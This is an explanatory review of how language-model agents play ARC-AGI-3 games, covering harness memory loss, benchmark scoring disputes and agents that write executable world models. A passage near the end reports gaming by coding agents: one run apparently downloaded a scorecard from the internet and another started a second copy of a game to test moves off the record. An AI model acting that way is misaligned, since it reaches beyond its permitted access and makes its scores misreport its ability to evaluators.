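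The conflict with Monea and colleagues is smaller than it looks. In their successful methods, a program used the rewards to delete failed guesses from the record before giving it to the model, which only had to imitate the rest. When the model had to use the rewards itself, it learned little there too. The conflict with Song and colleagues is harder to resolve, because both studies gave models their unfiltered attempts with rewards attached. Song and colleagues also found that 29% of the attention heads they examined in one model weighted an attempt differently depending on its reward. Attention heads are the parts of a network that control which earlier text affects the next word. But a reward can affect a model's internal processing without changing its answer much, as Kwon and colleagues found.

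On balance, this evidence suggests that models with fixed weights readily imitate what is in their input but less reliably use labels marking whether it worked. When a model wins a level in ARC-AGI-3, the text it wrote along the way may therefore matter more than the win.

A model may also draw the right conclusion and not act on it. Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) call this the *knowing-doing gap* in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*. They gave Google's Gemma 2 models a row of buttons with different average rewards and 50 presses to earn as much as possible. A standard solution is the upper confidence bound (UCB) rule, which is to add a bonus to each button's average reward so far and press the button with the highest total. The bonus is larger for buttons pressed less often, so the player keeps checking neglected ones.

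The researchers asked the largest model, with 27 billion parameters, to write out the UCB rule, do the calculation and then act on it. Its calculation identified the right button 87% of the time. But when the calculation was correct, the model pressed that button only 21% of the time, and 58% of the time (64% according to the paper's introduction) it pressed the best of the buttons it had already tried.

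With ten buttons, this model tried an average of only 6.5 of them in 50 presses. When the researchers had it press every button once at the start, it did nearly as well as UCB. So it could choose well once it had the evidence, but it seldom gathered that evidence on its own. Reinforcement learning helped a smaller model explore more, particularly with an extra reward for pressing an untried button, which raised the share of buttons it tried from about 50% to 70%.

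The models in this experiment are small and old, but their behaviour resembles both of Opus 4.7's failures. Pressing the best button so far is like staying with the first theory that won a level. Calculating the right button and then pressing a different one is like finding the movable axis in ar25 and then trying to punch holes. GPT-5.5 did something similar in ka59, where it identified the targets and the second character but never committed to a plan based on them.

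### How many levels an agent needs

When agents learn by changing their weights, researchers can directly measure how many training levels the agents need before their success carries over to new ones. Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018) did this in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* with CoinRun, the game about reaching a coin. A program generated the levels, so the researchers could train agents on sets of any size and test them on unseen levels. Every agent trained for 256 million time steps.

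| Levels in the training set | Small network: training levels won | Small network: new levels won | Larger network: training levels won | Larger network: new levels won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99% | 67% | 99% | 67% |
| 500 | 98% | 71% | 99% | 80% |
| 4,000 | 90% | 78% | 98% | 96% |
| 16,000 | 89% | 88% | 98% | 98% |
| Unlimited | 91% | 90% | 98% | 98% |

Success in training was a poor guide to success on new levels. The small network won 99% of its training levels when it had 100 of them. With 16,000, it won only 89% of them but did much better on new levels. An agent trained on few levels can learn what to do at particular places in those levels, and it earns the same reward as if it had learned to avoid obstacles in general.

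The number of levels an agent needs to train on depends on the game. In a maze game that showed only the agent's immediate surroundings, an agent trained on 1,000 mazes won 92% of those and 68% of new ones. The gap didn't close completely until the training set had 128,000 mazes.

Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019), in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, extended the method to 16 games, together called Procgen. Agents had to train on as many as 10,000 levels before they did as well on new levels as on the ones they had trained on. The researchers also trained agents on levels in a fixed order, as in an ordinary video game. An agent moved to the next level only by winning, and a loss ended the run. Most agents became competent at the first several levels, but when the researchers put the levels in random order, they found that the agents had learned "almost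 nothing" about the game in general.

Longer training on the same levels doesn't necessarily help an agent on new ones. Keshari (2026), in *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, trained agents on 200 levels of eight Procgen games and compared them with a player that pressed buttons at random. In the game heist, training for 25 million steps instead of 8 million raised the average return on the training levels to 6.94, against 3.54 for random play. On new levels, the agents were indistinguishable from random play after 8 million steps and did no better after 25 million. Heist was the clearest failure, but in five of the eight games the agents clearly beat random play on new levels even after the shorter training.

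Keshari's results also show that measured transfer can depend heavily on how the agent picks its actions. In the game miner, an agent that chose actions at random according to its learned probabilities scored five times as much as random play on new levels. When the same agent always took its most probable action, it scored less than random play. An agent that always makes the same choice in the same situation can repeat a failing move indefinitely, while one that varies its choices may eventually get past the obstacle.

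More recent work separates new levels from new rules. *Witness* (2026) trained agents on fixed levels of puzzle games and tested them on different boards with the same rules. The gains carried over, and the gap between old and new boards didn't grow with training, so the researchers chose to add games with different rules instead of more boards for each game. Their comparison covers only four games, and it doesn't contradict the Procgen results, since the number of levels an agent needs varies widely between games. *RLVE* (2025) found that training language models on more environments improved results on 50 environments they had not trained on, and that more data from a single environment wasn't enough to do this.

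Adding more levels won't reveal an agent's mistake if the agent can win every level despite it. In Cobbe and colleagues' version of CoinRun, the coin is always at the far right. An agent that won 98% of new levels might have learned to reach the coin or just to run right. Both strategies win these levels equally often, so no number of wins would show which one it had learned. A few levels with the coin somewhere else, like those Langosco and colleagues added, would give better evidence. Opus 4.7 could likewise have won any number of levels like the first one in ka59 without finding out what a click does.

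### Skinner's pigeons

Psychologists were arguing over how a lucky reward affects later behaviour long before language models existed. In 1948, B. F. Skinner put hungry pigeons in a cage where food appeared at regular intervals, whatever the birds did. Six of the eight developed odd routines. One turned anticlockwise between deliveries, and another kept thrusting its head into an upper corner of the cage.

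Skinner thought each bird had happened to be making some movement when the food arrived. The food strengthened that movement, so the bird was more likely to be making it at the next delivery, which strengthened it again. He compared the result to superstition.

In 1971, John Staddon and Virginia Simmelhag reported repeating the experiment and recording what the birds did throughout each interval. Turning and similar movements tended to occur early in the interval, when food wasn't due for a while. As the delivery approached, most birds pecked. In the early sessions, the birds often had their heads in the food opening when food arrived. By Skinner's account, that movement should have taken over, but pecking replaced it. Staddon and Simmelhag concluded that the routines came mainly from how pigeons naturally behave when they expect food at a certain time, not from accidental reward.

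ARC Prize's account of ka59 resembles Skinner's account of his pigeons. Opus clicked, won and kept clicking, so the win may have strengthened its theory of the click. The comparison isn't exact, because Opus's actions caused the win, while the pigeons' movements had no effect on the food. But Staddon and Simmelhag's objection still applies, because Opus already believed in teleportation before it won and might have clicked each target in level 2 just as persistently without the win. Kwon and colleagues' finding that rewards in the input have little effect makes this more plausible.

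Researchers could test whether winning level 1 makes a model slower to abandon the teleportation theory. They would start the model at level 2 twice, once with a record of level 1 that includes the win and once with the same record cut off just before it. If the model abandons the theory equally quickly both times, the win had no such effect.

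## Whether the fault lies in the model or in the test setup

A language model with fixed weights learns only from text it can still read. If the harness deletes the text containing what the model learned from a level, the model may seem to have learned nothing from that level.

ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* treats all three failures as the models' own. It doesn't set out a formal argument for this, but taken with the foundation's testing policy it implies one:

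- The model sees every frame of the game.
- It may write notes, which it can read on later turns.
- People win the same games under similar conditions.
- The model fails anyway, and its written reasoning contains the mistakes.
- The failure is therefore the model's.

Each step is at least partly true. The claim about notes was the first to run into trouble.

### What the harness deleted

OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol had solved a long-standing problem in mathematics and finished the game Pokémon FireRed, yet it scored 7.8% on the semi-private ARC-AGI-3 games. This puzzled OpenAI, so it looked into the harness. In the attempts OpenAI read, the model reasoned for a long time about each move and made little progress. OpenAI traced much of the confusion to how the official harness handled memory.

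A reasoning model works out what to do in private text before each reply. The harness deleted this text after every action. GPT-5.6 Sol could still read its past moves and the brief notes beside them, but not the plans and inferences behind them, so it had to work the game out again on each turn. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters.

The record holds at most 42 full screens, because each screen has 4,096 cells and each cell takes at least one character to write out. The model does see every frame, but only for a while, and by its hundredth action it can still see less than half of the game it has played.

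OpenAI wrote its own harness, which kept the model's private reasoning and replaced deletion with *compaction*. When the history gets too long, the model continues from a summary of it. OpenAI trains its models to work this way and uses the same settings in ChatGPT and its programming tool Codex. On the public games, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it used about a sixth as many output tokens. It completed all six levels of cd82, the game with the container of paint. No leading model had got past level 1 of that game with the official harness.

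The fall in tokens supports OpenAI's explanation. The model wrote much less because it no longer had to interpret the game from scratch before every move. If it had won more levels by reasoning more, it would have written more.

However, OpenAI was testing its own product, and on games that anyone can study. It also reported only the combined effect of keeping the reasoning and compacting the history, so its figures don't show which change mattered more.

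### Which failures lost memory can explain

Lost memory best fits the ar25 run, in which Opus 4.7 discovered the movable mirror axis at step 227 and then failed to use it. If the model stated the discovery only in its private reasoning, a harness that deletes reasoning would have removed it before step 228. The replay would still contain the discovery, so the model would appear to have known the rule and ignored it.

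GPT-5.5 may list ideas without settling on one for a similar reason. A model that has to interpret a game afresh on every turn could compare it to Tetris on any of them. ARC Prize called this a failure to compress, but the model would also behave this way if it did form short theories and the harness kept deleting them.

The evidence from cd82 is mixed. Opus 4.7 knew what two of its actions did by step 6, when every screen was still in view, so the limit on the history can't have been the problem at that point. The deletion of its reasoning might have been the problem, if it stopped the model from building on a half-formed plan. This is plausible because GPT-5.6 Sol got stuck with one harness and finished the game with the other. But GPT-5.6 Sol is a stronger model than Opus 4.7, which might have failed even with a full memory.

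Memory loss can't explain why GPT-5.5 compared ls20 to Breakout, because that sort of resemblance is there from the first screen, before the harness has deleted anything. Memory loss could make the analogy last longer, if "this is Breakout" stays in the notes after the harness has deleted the observations that refute it.

Forgetting also doesn't explain ka59 well, because Opus carried its false belief about clicking into level 2. Forgetting should remove false rules as easily as true ones, unless the model has written them down. Keeping the reasoning might even make this failure worse, because the model would carry forward its argument for teleportation as well as the conclusion.

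Opus 4.7 may not have lost its reasoning. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* describes a dispute over whether ARC Prize tested OpenAI's models through an older interface that lacked features Anthropic's interface already offered. If the Anthropic runs kept more of the model's reasoning, lost memory explains less of Opus's failures. A direct test would be to run the two May models again with their reasoning kept and count how often each failure occurs. OpenAI's experiment used a newer model and compared only scores, tokens and play.

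### ARC Prize's reply

ARC Prize answered that its official scores use one standard approach, without any provider's special settings, to keep comparisons fair. According to The Decoder, its co-founder François Chollet ruled out harnesses built for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format, but accepted general settings that any customer can use. He said that using different settings for different providers creates "a potential parity issue", but considers this acceptable if the settings and the cost are clearly reported. The Decoder took this as a concession that the official score had put OpenAI at a disadvantage.

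Under its current testing policy, ARC Prize may use the standard harness, which returns only a model's own notes, or the provider adapter, which manages memory much as OpenAI's harness did. It reports results from the two separately. By default, it gives models no tools for running code or searching the web.

ARC Prize defends the standard harness by arguing that it provides all the information required to win, and that a future artificial general intelligence should be able to win with it. This is a good reason to keep the test, but a model can get a low score even after working out a game's rules, because it must also judge, on every turn, which of its thoughts it will need later. Agents need that ability in real work too.

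It is also unclear how plainly the prompt invited the May models to take notes. It told them that they would see their whole reply again on the next turn. ARC Prize had reworded the default prompt to "explicitly invite carry-forward context alongside the action" by the time it announced Opus 4.8's score on 1 June. A model that normally keeps its private reasoning between turns has little reason to copy it into a reply, so the lack of an explicit invitation may have affected the results.

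### The same model in both setups

In September, ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra both ways on the semi-private games. It varied the model's reasoning effort, a setting for how much the model thinks before it replies.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
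| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

This is stronger evidence than OpenAI's own experiment, because ARC Prize ran the test and the games were not public. The best scores differ by 37 points, and the gap is at least 35 points at every level of effort. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra in the adapter with no reasoning effort beat Astra in the standard harness at maximum effort by 34 points.

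The adapter run also cost less at maximum effort, at $17,332 compared with $26,098 for the standard harness. Across the public and semi-private games, Astra solved 167 combinations of game and effort level in both setups. On these, the adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens and were about 3.7 times as fast.

Oddly, the table shows that Astra scored twice as high with no reasoning effort as with low effort on the standard harness. This may be because a model with private reasoning turned off has to think in its visible reply, which the harness keeps and the model can use as notes. At low effort, it may think privately instead, and the harness doesn't keep that reasoning. Chance may also play a part, since each ARC Prize score comes from a single run.

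### How much came from better models

Scores also rose steeply without any change to how models kept notes. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, by Zeng, Wang and colleagues, reports that the best verified score on the semi-private games rose from 0.51% in March to 7.78% in July. Later that month, Anthropic's Opus 5 reached 30.2% and finished five public games that no model had beaten, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). ARC Prize credited stronger logical reasoning, which let the model explore and plan more independently, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*.

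Faisal gives the newest models' standard and adapter scores from the results ARC Prize released on 4 December. The table lists them beside earlier results on the semi-private games.

| Model | Official or standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | 0.18% | – |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.43% | – |
| Opus 4.8 | 1.5% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
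| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |

ARC Prize's list of results confirms the right-hand figures for the last three models, at 97.46%, 100.00% and 97.72%. The list has one score per model and doesn't specify the setup, so Fable 5.2's place in the right-hand column is inferred from its much lower standard score. The standard scores for these three models come only from Faisal's report.

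Many news reports compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. TNW, which had made the comparison itself, later warned that the two scores came from different setups. In the standard harness, Astra scored 55 points higher than GPT-5.6 Sol, and switching Astra to the adapter added another 37. By this count, the better model accounts for about 60% of the rise. But that share depends on which change comes first. If ARC Prize had moved GPT-5.6 Sol to an adapter before replacing it with Astra, some of the 55 points might have been attributed to the harness.

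The left-hand column is the best evidence for ARC Prize's view of the May failures. Later models played the same kind of games, also lost their private reasoning, and still earned most of the available score. A model could therefore win by extracting the information it needed and writing it down, which the May models couldn't do. Keeping their private reasoning would probably not have been enough for them to win. If it had tripled GPT-5.5's score, as it did for GPT-5.6 Sol, the result would still have been only about 1.3%.

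A score from either setup measures a model and its memory together. The gap between the setups ranges from about 16 points for Fable 5.2 to 48 for Gemini 4 Argon, and Fable 5.2's gap may be smaller because it writes better notes. Fable 5.2 also ranks ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra in the standard harness but behind it with the adapter.

Budgets changed as well. ARC Prize's written policy limits a semi-private run to $10,000, which Opus 4.8 exceeded in June. Astra's 12 runs in September cost between about $17,000 and $50,000 each. There is no sign that a spending limit stopped the May models, but comparisons of scores over time also depend on how much ARC Prize was willing to spend.

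### The Duke harness

Both sides of the argument have used an earlier test with a harness from Duke University. The harness gave Opus 4.6, an older Anthropic model, general tools for reading files, searching them and running commands. ARC Prize's technical paper reports that in a variant of the game tr87, the model scored 0% without the harness and 97.1% with it. In the game bp35, it scored 0% with or without the harness.

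The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* describes the first game as known and the second as unfamiliar. It reports ARC Prize's interpretation that the model could evidently perceive the games and use the interface, but that hand-built strategies did not transfer. On this view, the official test should exclude hand-built harnesses because including them would measure the intelligence of the people who built them.

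The tr87 result shows that a score of 0% need not reflect a limit of the model's weights. It is weaker evidence about perception, because a model that can run commands can write a program to find the objects in a grid of numbers. The tools may therefore have supplied the perception that the model lacked when it had to read the grid directly. The bp35 result shows that the tools weren't enough for every game, but it doesn't show what was missing. Two games are also too few to tell how often such a harness helps.

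ARC Prize's objection applies less to OpenAI's settings than to the Duke harness, because OpenAI's settings contain nothing about games. They keep text that the model wrote.

### Whether the public games are too easy

The May replays came from the public games. Some critics think the benchmark is easier than its scores suggest. If simple strategies can win a game, winning is weak evidence that the player understands it. The tutorials are designed to be winnable with simple strategies, and Rudakov and colleagues' program won many preview levels by systematic search.

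But the official limit on actions leaves little room for such a search. If the games were easy, the May results would also look worse for the models, because a model that lost would have missed even the simple strategies that work. The doubt applies mainly to high scores on the public set. For example, Zeng and colleagues report 99% there with a harness designed for these games, but wherever the first model scored below 80, they had another model try and kept the higher score.

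ARC Prize has given opposite accounts of which set is harder. Its technical paper says that the private games are harder than the public ones, but its testing policy says that the public games are harder than the semi-private ones and that models should score higher on the latter. With the official harness, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the semi-private ones, the opposite of what the policy predicts. One model's results can't settle which set is harder, but they are a reason not to compare scores across the two sets. The headline claim that GPT-5.6 Sol beat Opus 5 rests on such a comparison, between Sol's 38.3% on the public games and Opus 5's 30.2% on the semi-private ones.

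### The comparison with people

ARC Prize says people can solve all of its games, but a game qualified if at least two of ten players solved it, so this doesn't mean that a typical person finishes them all. OpenAI estimates from the official gameplay logs that the average human tester would score 48% on the public games.

The gap between 48% and 100% arises partly because the baseline leaves out people who don't finish a level. Suppose ten people try a level. Five give up, and the others finish in 10, 15, 20, 30 and 40 actions, so the baseline is 20. The two fastest get the maximum of 115%, the middle finisher gets 100%, the next two get 44% and 25%, and the five who gave up get 0%. The average for all ten is about 40%.

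This matters for GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 38.3% with its reasoning kept, much closer to an average tester's score than to a perfect one. It makes little difference to the May models, which scored below 1% on the semi-private games, because no plausible correction to the baseline would bring them near a typical person.

ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public, without selecting them for skill at puzzles. It paid them $115 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each game they completed. They tried about nine games per session, or about ten minutes per game, and had no scratch pad or way to run code.

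Even so, the conditions were not similar enough to support the argument. A person sees a coloured picture, while the model reads rows of text. A person also remembers a plan from one key press to the next, whereas the model in the standard harness is most like a player who forgets every private thought after each move and has only a record of recent screens and some short notes. In this respect the provider adapter allows a fairer comparison with people, although it makes providers harder to compare with each other. The model also has some advantages, such as an exact record of the screens it can still read and as much thinking time as its budget allows.

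ARC Prize found that once a leading model understands a game's mechanics, it generally plays about as efficiently as a person. The foundation had expected models to need many more actions than people, even in games they could finish. The result supports its view that low scores usually come from failing to work out the game, and seldom from slow play. It doesn't show whether the model never worked out the game or worked it out and then lost track of the answer.

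### What the written reasoning can prove

The May analysis relied on what the models wrote, and a person or program that already knows the winning strategy can easily read too much into such text. GPT-5.5 considered many ideas in each game, which made it more likely that one would match the correct strategy by luck. Picking out that idea afterwards makes it look as if the model had the answer and dropped it, when it may have had no more reason to believe that idea than the others.

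A model's actions are better evidence when they agree with what it wrote. In ka59, for example, the replay records both where Opus clicked and its theory of clicking, so a reader can check whether the clicks follow from the theory. A written prediction before each click would be even better evidence, because a reader could check it against the next screen.

GPT-5.5's failure is harder to diagnose because its available reasoning comes from separate runs that ARC Prize made in analysis mode. If the explanations it wrote there were part of its reply, the harness would have returned them on the next turn, so the model would have had better notes than in the official runs, which scored 0.43%. Lost memory would then be a less likely explanation for its shifting theories, because it kept changing them with its earlier interpretations still in context. But in the official runs, the model may have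 reached a sensible theory in its hidden reasoning, then had to start again on the next move. Without the reasoning from those runs, the replays don't show whether this happened.

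## Agents that write down and test their model

If a model writes its theory of a game as a program, anyone can run the program and compare its predictions with the record of the game, which is impossible when the theory stays in the model's hidden reasoning. Researchers call such a program an *executable world model*. An earlier system, WorldCoder, wrote these programs for environments whose objects its designers had already labelled. An agent playing ARC-AGI-3 starts with only a grid of colours, so it has to work out the objects and the goal as well.

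### From a grid to a plan

Most agents of this kind repeat the same loop:

1. Turn the grid into a few variables, such as the position of a piece and whether a door is open.
2. Write a program that takes those variables and an action and predicts the next state, including whether the level ends.
3. Run the program on every recorded transition and compare its predictions with what happened.
4. Revise the program wherever it was wrong, then replay the whole record in case the revision has broken a rule that used to work.
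5. Search inside the program for a sequence of actions that reaches the goal. This takes computing time but uses no actions in the game.
6. Carry out the plan one action at a time, and stop at the first wrong prediction.

Suppose a game has a lift in a shaft with seven floors. One key raises the lift, another lowers it, and a third picks up or puts down a crate on the lift's floor. Level 1 has no crate. The agent presses "up" three times, the lift goes from floor 1 to floors 3, 5 and 7, and the level ends. The agent writes a program in which "up" adds two floors, and the program reproduces all three transitions.

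Level 2 has a crate on floor 1 and a mark on the wall at floor 5, and the agent guesses that the crate belongs at the mark. A search inside the program finds the plan "pick up, up, up, put down". The agent picks up the crate and presses "up". The program predicts floor 3, but the lift stops at floor 2. The agent cancels the rest of the plan, which would have left the crate on floor 3, and looks for a better rule.

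| Press of "up" | Floor reached | "Adds two" | "Adds two in level 1, one in level 2" | "Adds two if empty, one if loaded" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1, empty, from floor 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Level 1, empty, from floor 3 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Level 1, empty, from floor 5 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Level 2, loaded, from floor 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Level 2, empty, from floor 2 | Not tried | 4 | 3 | 4 |

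The failed prediction rules out the original program, but both revisions fit the whole record. Both also lead to the same plan for the rest of level 2, so the agent could win with either. To tell them apart, the agent would have to put the crate down and press "up" once with an empty lift.

This loop helps against each of the failures that ARC Prize named in May. An agent with a "True Local Effect, False World Model" can correctly note that "up" raises the lift, but a program has to specify how far the lift goes in every situation, so a wrong rule produces a visible error. The loop helps against a "Wrong Level of Abstraction" because terms borrowed from another game have to yield predictions. A program that treats ls20 as Breakout will predict a moving ball, and the next screen won't show one. Keeping one program for the whole game addresses "Solved The Level, Didn't Learn The Game", because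 the agent starts each level with rules it can run. The program must also predict when a level ends, so a win that comes earlier than predicted, or doesn't come at all, shows that the agent's theory of the goal is wrong.

ARC Prize's analysis didn't compare agents that write programs with agents that don't, so it can't show that writing programs would have prevented these failures. Several later experiments are relevant to that question.

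### A system that sometimes committed too early

*Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents* (Rodionov, 2026) described an early version in May. For each game, Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, had to fill in empty templates for the game's rules, the drawing of the screen and the planner. Helper programs replayed the record and carried out plans. A script repeatedly prompted Codex to replace special cases with simpler, shared rules, because a simple rule that fits a short record is more likely to hold in new situations than a list of exceptions.

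With GPT-5.5, the system finished 15 of the 25 public games and scored 58.1%. With the older GPT-5.4, it finished eight and scored 41.3%. However, GPT-5.4 did much better in some games. In dc22, it completed four of the six levels, while GPT-5.5 spent 1,586 actions on the first level without completing it. In ft09, GPT-5.4 scored 100% and GPT-5.5 scored 57.8%. Each model played each game only once, so GPT-5.4's better results in these games probably reflect chance more than ability.

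Rodionov suggests that the agent sometimes settles on a wrong model too early, then keeps refining it and planning with it when it should be considering alternatives. This would be the same failure that ARC Prize saw in Opus 4.7, except that here the model is a program the agent maintains. The paper offers this as a possible explanation but doesn't test it. One proposed remedy is to have several agents build separate models but let only one of them act.

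An agent that can run code can also score points without learning the game. In an older version of the test software, one run on dc22 appears to have downloaded a scorecard or related material from the internet. Another appears to have started a second copy of a game, where it could try moves without using up scored actions. Rodionov discarded those results, blocked general internet access and hid the names of the games and the benchmark.

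### What each part contributes

The May system combined a program, requests for simplification and replay checks, so it was impossible to tell from its score which of them helped. In July, *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (Rodionov, 2026) compared four versions that added these parts one at a time. The simplest version had to maintain only a written description of the game. All four could run Python, so they differed in whether the agent had to maintain a program, not in whether it could use code.

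| Model and reasoning effort | Written description | Program added | Simplification added | Replay checks added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high | 34.2% | 33.5% | 30.6% | 39.2% |
| GPT-5.4, extra high | 40.7% | 44.7% | 53.1% | 53.7% |
| GPT-5.5, high | 58.9% | 51.2% | 58.4% | 65.6% |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 72.5% | 69.7% | 73.1% | 74.8% |

Requiring a program lowered the score by an average of 1.8 points. Simplification then raised it by 4.0 points, and replay checks raised it by another 4.5. Simplification hurt only the weakest combination, GPT-5.4 at high effort, perhaps because rewriting a world model that isn't yet stable can damage it. Changing the language model and its effort had a much larger effect, with the average across the four versions rising from 34.4% in the top row to 72.5% in the bottom row.

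Rodionov then tested the newer GPT-5.6 Sol with an updated harness. With the full version, which includes a program, simplification and replay checks, it completed all 183 public levels and scored about 99% at both extra-high and maximum effort. With only a written description, it scored 92.3% at extra-high effort and 96.0% at maximum effort, where it also completed every level and used 41% fewer actions than the human baseline. A sufficiently strong model therefore doesn't need to maintain a program to finish these games. In the main comparison, token costs for the full version were also 1.8 to 3.3 times those for the version with a written description.

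With one run per game, differences of a few points mean little. On one game, GPT-5.5 with all the checks scored 4.8% at extra-high effort, although it had scored 85.9% at high effort and the version with only a description scored 90.6%. Rodionov attributes such runs to tunnel vision. A later version interrupted the agent after repeated failures with a prompt to consider what it might have missed and form a new hypothesis. The score rose from 74.8% to 82.0%, but Rodionov had also made the game software faster, so the prompt may not account for the whole gain.

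The version with replay checks also received fixed templates and other helper programs, which may account for part of its lead. It had a tool for stopping a plan at the first wrong prediction, but its instructions never mentioned the tool, so the comparison provides little evidence about the last step of the loop.

### Schema

Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) did test that step in *Schema*. Schema is the harness behind the 99% score that Zeng and colleagues announced in July, which they got by rerunning low-scoring games with a stronger model or setting. The same rerun rule gave 95.35% with GPT-5.6 Sol. The September paper reports each model's score separately.

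| Model | Ordinary coding tools | Schema |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 45.4% | 86.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, extra-high effort | 57.4% | 91.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, maximum effort | 62.3% | 96.7% |
| Fable 5 | 58.7% | 99.2% |

These models scored between 1.2% and 20.2% with the official harness and no tools. Access to code and files therefore accounts for a large part of the improvement, and Schema adds another 34 to 41 points.

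In level 3 of ls20, for example, the agent's program had no rule for an object that changes the colour of the key. It predicted that the key would stay orange, but the key turned blue. The harness cancelled the rest of the plan and reported that the program now explained 138 of 139 transitions. After the agent added the missing rule, the program explained all 139, and a search that covered 795 different states found a way to finish the level in 15 steps. Colour doesn't matter in the first two levels of ls20, so winning them had given the agent no reason to include the rule.

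To find out which parts mattered, Zeng and colleagues removed them one at a time and had Opus 4.8 play the ten public games that take people the most actions.

| Version of Schema | Score |
|---|---|
| Complete | 72.9% |
| Without replaying the record | 62.3% |
| Without searching for plans in the program | 59.2% |
| With prose in place of the program | 58.8% |
| Without stopping at wrong predictions | 52.4% |

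The largest loss came from letting the agent continue a plan after a wrong prediction. In level 2 of ls20, the player has limited energy and can use each refuelling station only once. An agent that wasn't made to stop after a wrong prediction assumed that it could reuse stations. It took 42 more actions after its first wrong prediction, went back to an empty station and ran out of energy. Across the ten games, this version took 58% of its actions after a prediction in the same plan had failed.

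Replaying the record helps an agent keep what it has already learned. In ar25, an agent that didn't do this revised its program in a way that improved predictions for the current level, but the program's agreement with the whole record fell from 97.7% to 65.2%. Searching for plans helps even when the rules are right. In level 5 of ls20, an agent had a program that matched all 252 transitions recorded up to the start of the level, but it worked out its route by hand rather than by search and took 233 actions, compared with 65 for the complete system.

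Schema did about 14 points worse with prose in place of the program, while Rodionov found that requiring a program can make an agent slightly worse. These results don't necessarily conflict, because an agent can't replay or search a prose description, so Schema's prose version loses those functions too. The closest comparison in Rodionov's study is between the written description and the version with every part added. The full version did better in all six settings, by 2 to 13 points. Together, the two studies suggest that writing a program has little value unless the agent also tests it.

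Schema's rules also stayed useful over long runs. In MazeBench, a world of 256 connected rooms, GPT-6 Astra learned that the player slides on ice until something stops it. About 25,000 actions later, after the harness had condensed the model's context at least 20 times, its program used the same rule to plan a 38-step route through a new ice maze. Every step went as predicted. After about 20,000 actions, the program was 2,012 lines long, while an agent that kept notes in prose had written 6,133 lines.

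### Choosing what to test

The agent in *OPINE-World* (Courtis, Li and Sanner, 2026) is designed to look for evidence to test its program, rather than rely on whatever evidence its play happens to produce. It also keeps notes in ordinary language for ideas still too vague to code, such as that a tile's colour may affect what a click does, and a table of what has happened to each type of object after each action in each context.

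The table shows the agent where its knowledge is weak. Mixed results for the same action and context are a sign that the agent's description is too coarse. The agent looks for a feature that separates the results, then gives each remaining group a priority for further testing:

priority = 1 − (count of the most common result) / (1 + number of observations).

If the agent has clicked a blue tile once, the priority of clicking one again is 1 − 1/2, or 0.5. After four clicks with the same result, it falls to 1 − 4/5, or 0.2. If one of the four had a different result, it is 1 − 3/5, or 0.4. The agent therefore favours actions that it has rarely tried or can't yet explain.

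The agent also learns from its attempts to win. If a prediction fails while it follows a plan that should reach the goal, it has found an error that matters for the goal. The table covers the opposite case, where the agent's program lacks a mechanic and so can't produce a plan that would reveal it.

OPINE-World scored 78.4% on the public games with Opus 4.8 and 84.3% with GPT-5.5. Without the table, the score fell by 20.2 points, which is good evidence that choosing experiments deliberately helps. Courtis and colleagues present the Opus result as an improvement from 1.5%, the model's official score without tools. A fairer baseline is the 45.4% that Zeng and colleagues reported for the same model with ordinary coding tools.

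### Keeping the whole record

Other researchers give the agent a complete history and let it decide whether to write a program. *PRO-LONG* (Fox, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a harness that logs every action, the agent's summary of its plan and the resulting screen. The agent searches the log with text commands or Python. For example, it can find each score change and examine the actions just before it.

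A summary has to leave something out, and the agent may not learn until much later which detail it needed. A complete log keeps every detail, and the agent can search it with code even when it runs to more than 100,000 lines. On the public games, the same coding agents scored an average of 18 points higher with the log than without it. Extra tools for writing notes added little. The log helped most clearly in games whose rules an agent can't work out from the current screen.

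With Fable 5, PRO-LONG scored 97.4%, counting the better of two runs on each game. With GPT-5.5 and a limit of 500 actions per game, it averaged 41.2%, below the best earlier harness's 45.1%, but used less than a fifth as many tokens. Fox and colleagues also describe a run of the game s5i5 in which Fable 5 wrote its own simulator, although the harness didn't require it. Fable 5 replayed the logged actions through the simulator, compared the results with the recorded screens and corrected a rule. A capable agent with a full record may build an executable world model when it needs one, which could explain why Rodionov's agents did so well with only a written description.

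*Tycho* (2026) gives every version of its agent the same view of the history, whether or not that version builds a world model, so that the benefit of a program isn't confused with the benefit of a good record. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists Tycho at 100.0% on the public games and another entry, Retrodict, at 99.9%. Retrodict makes the agent show that a proposed rule accounts for the recorded history before using actions on it. Developers report these scores themselves, and ARC Prize doesn't usually check them.

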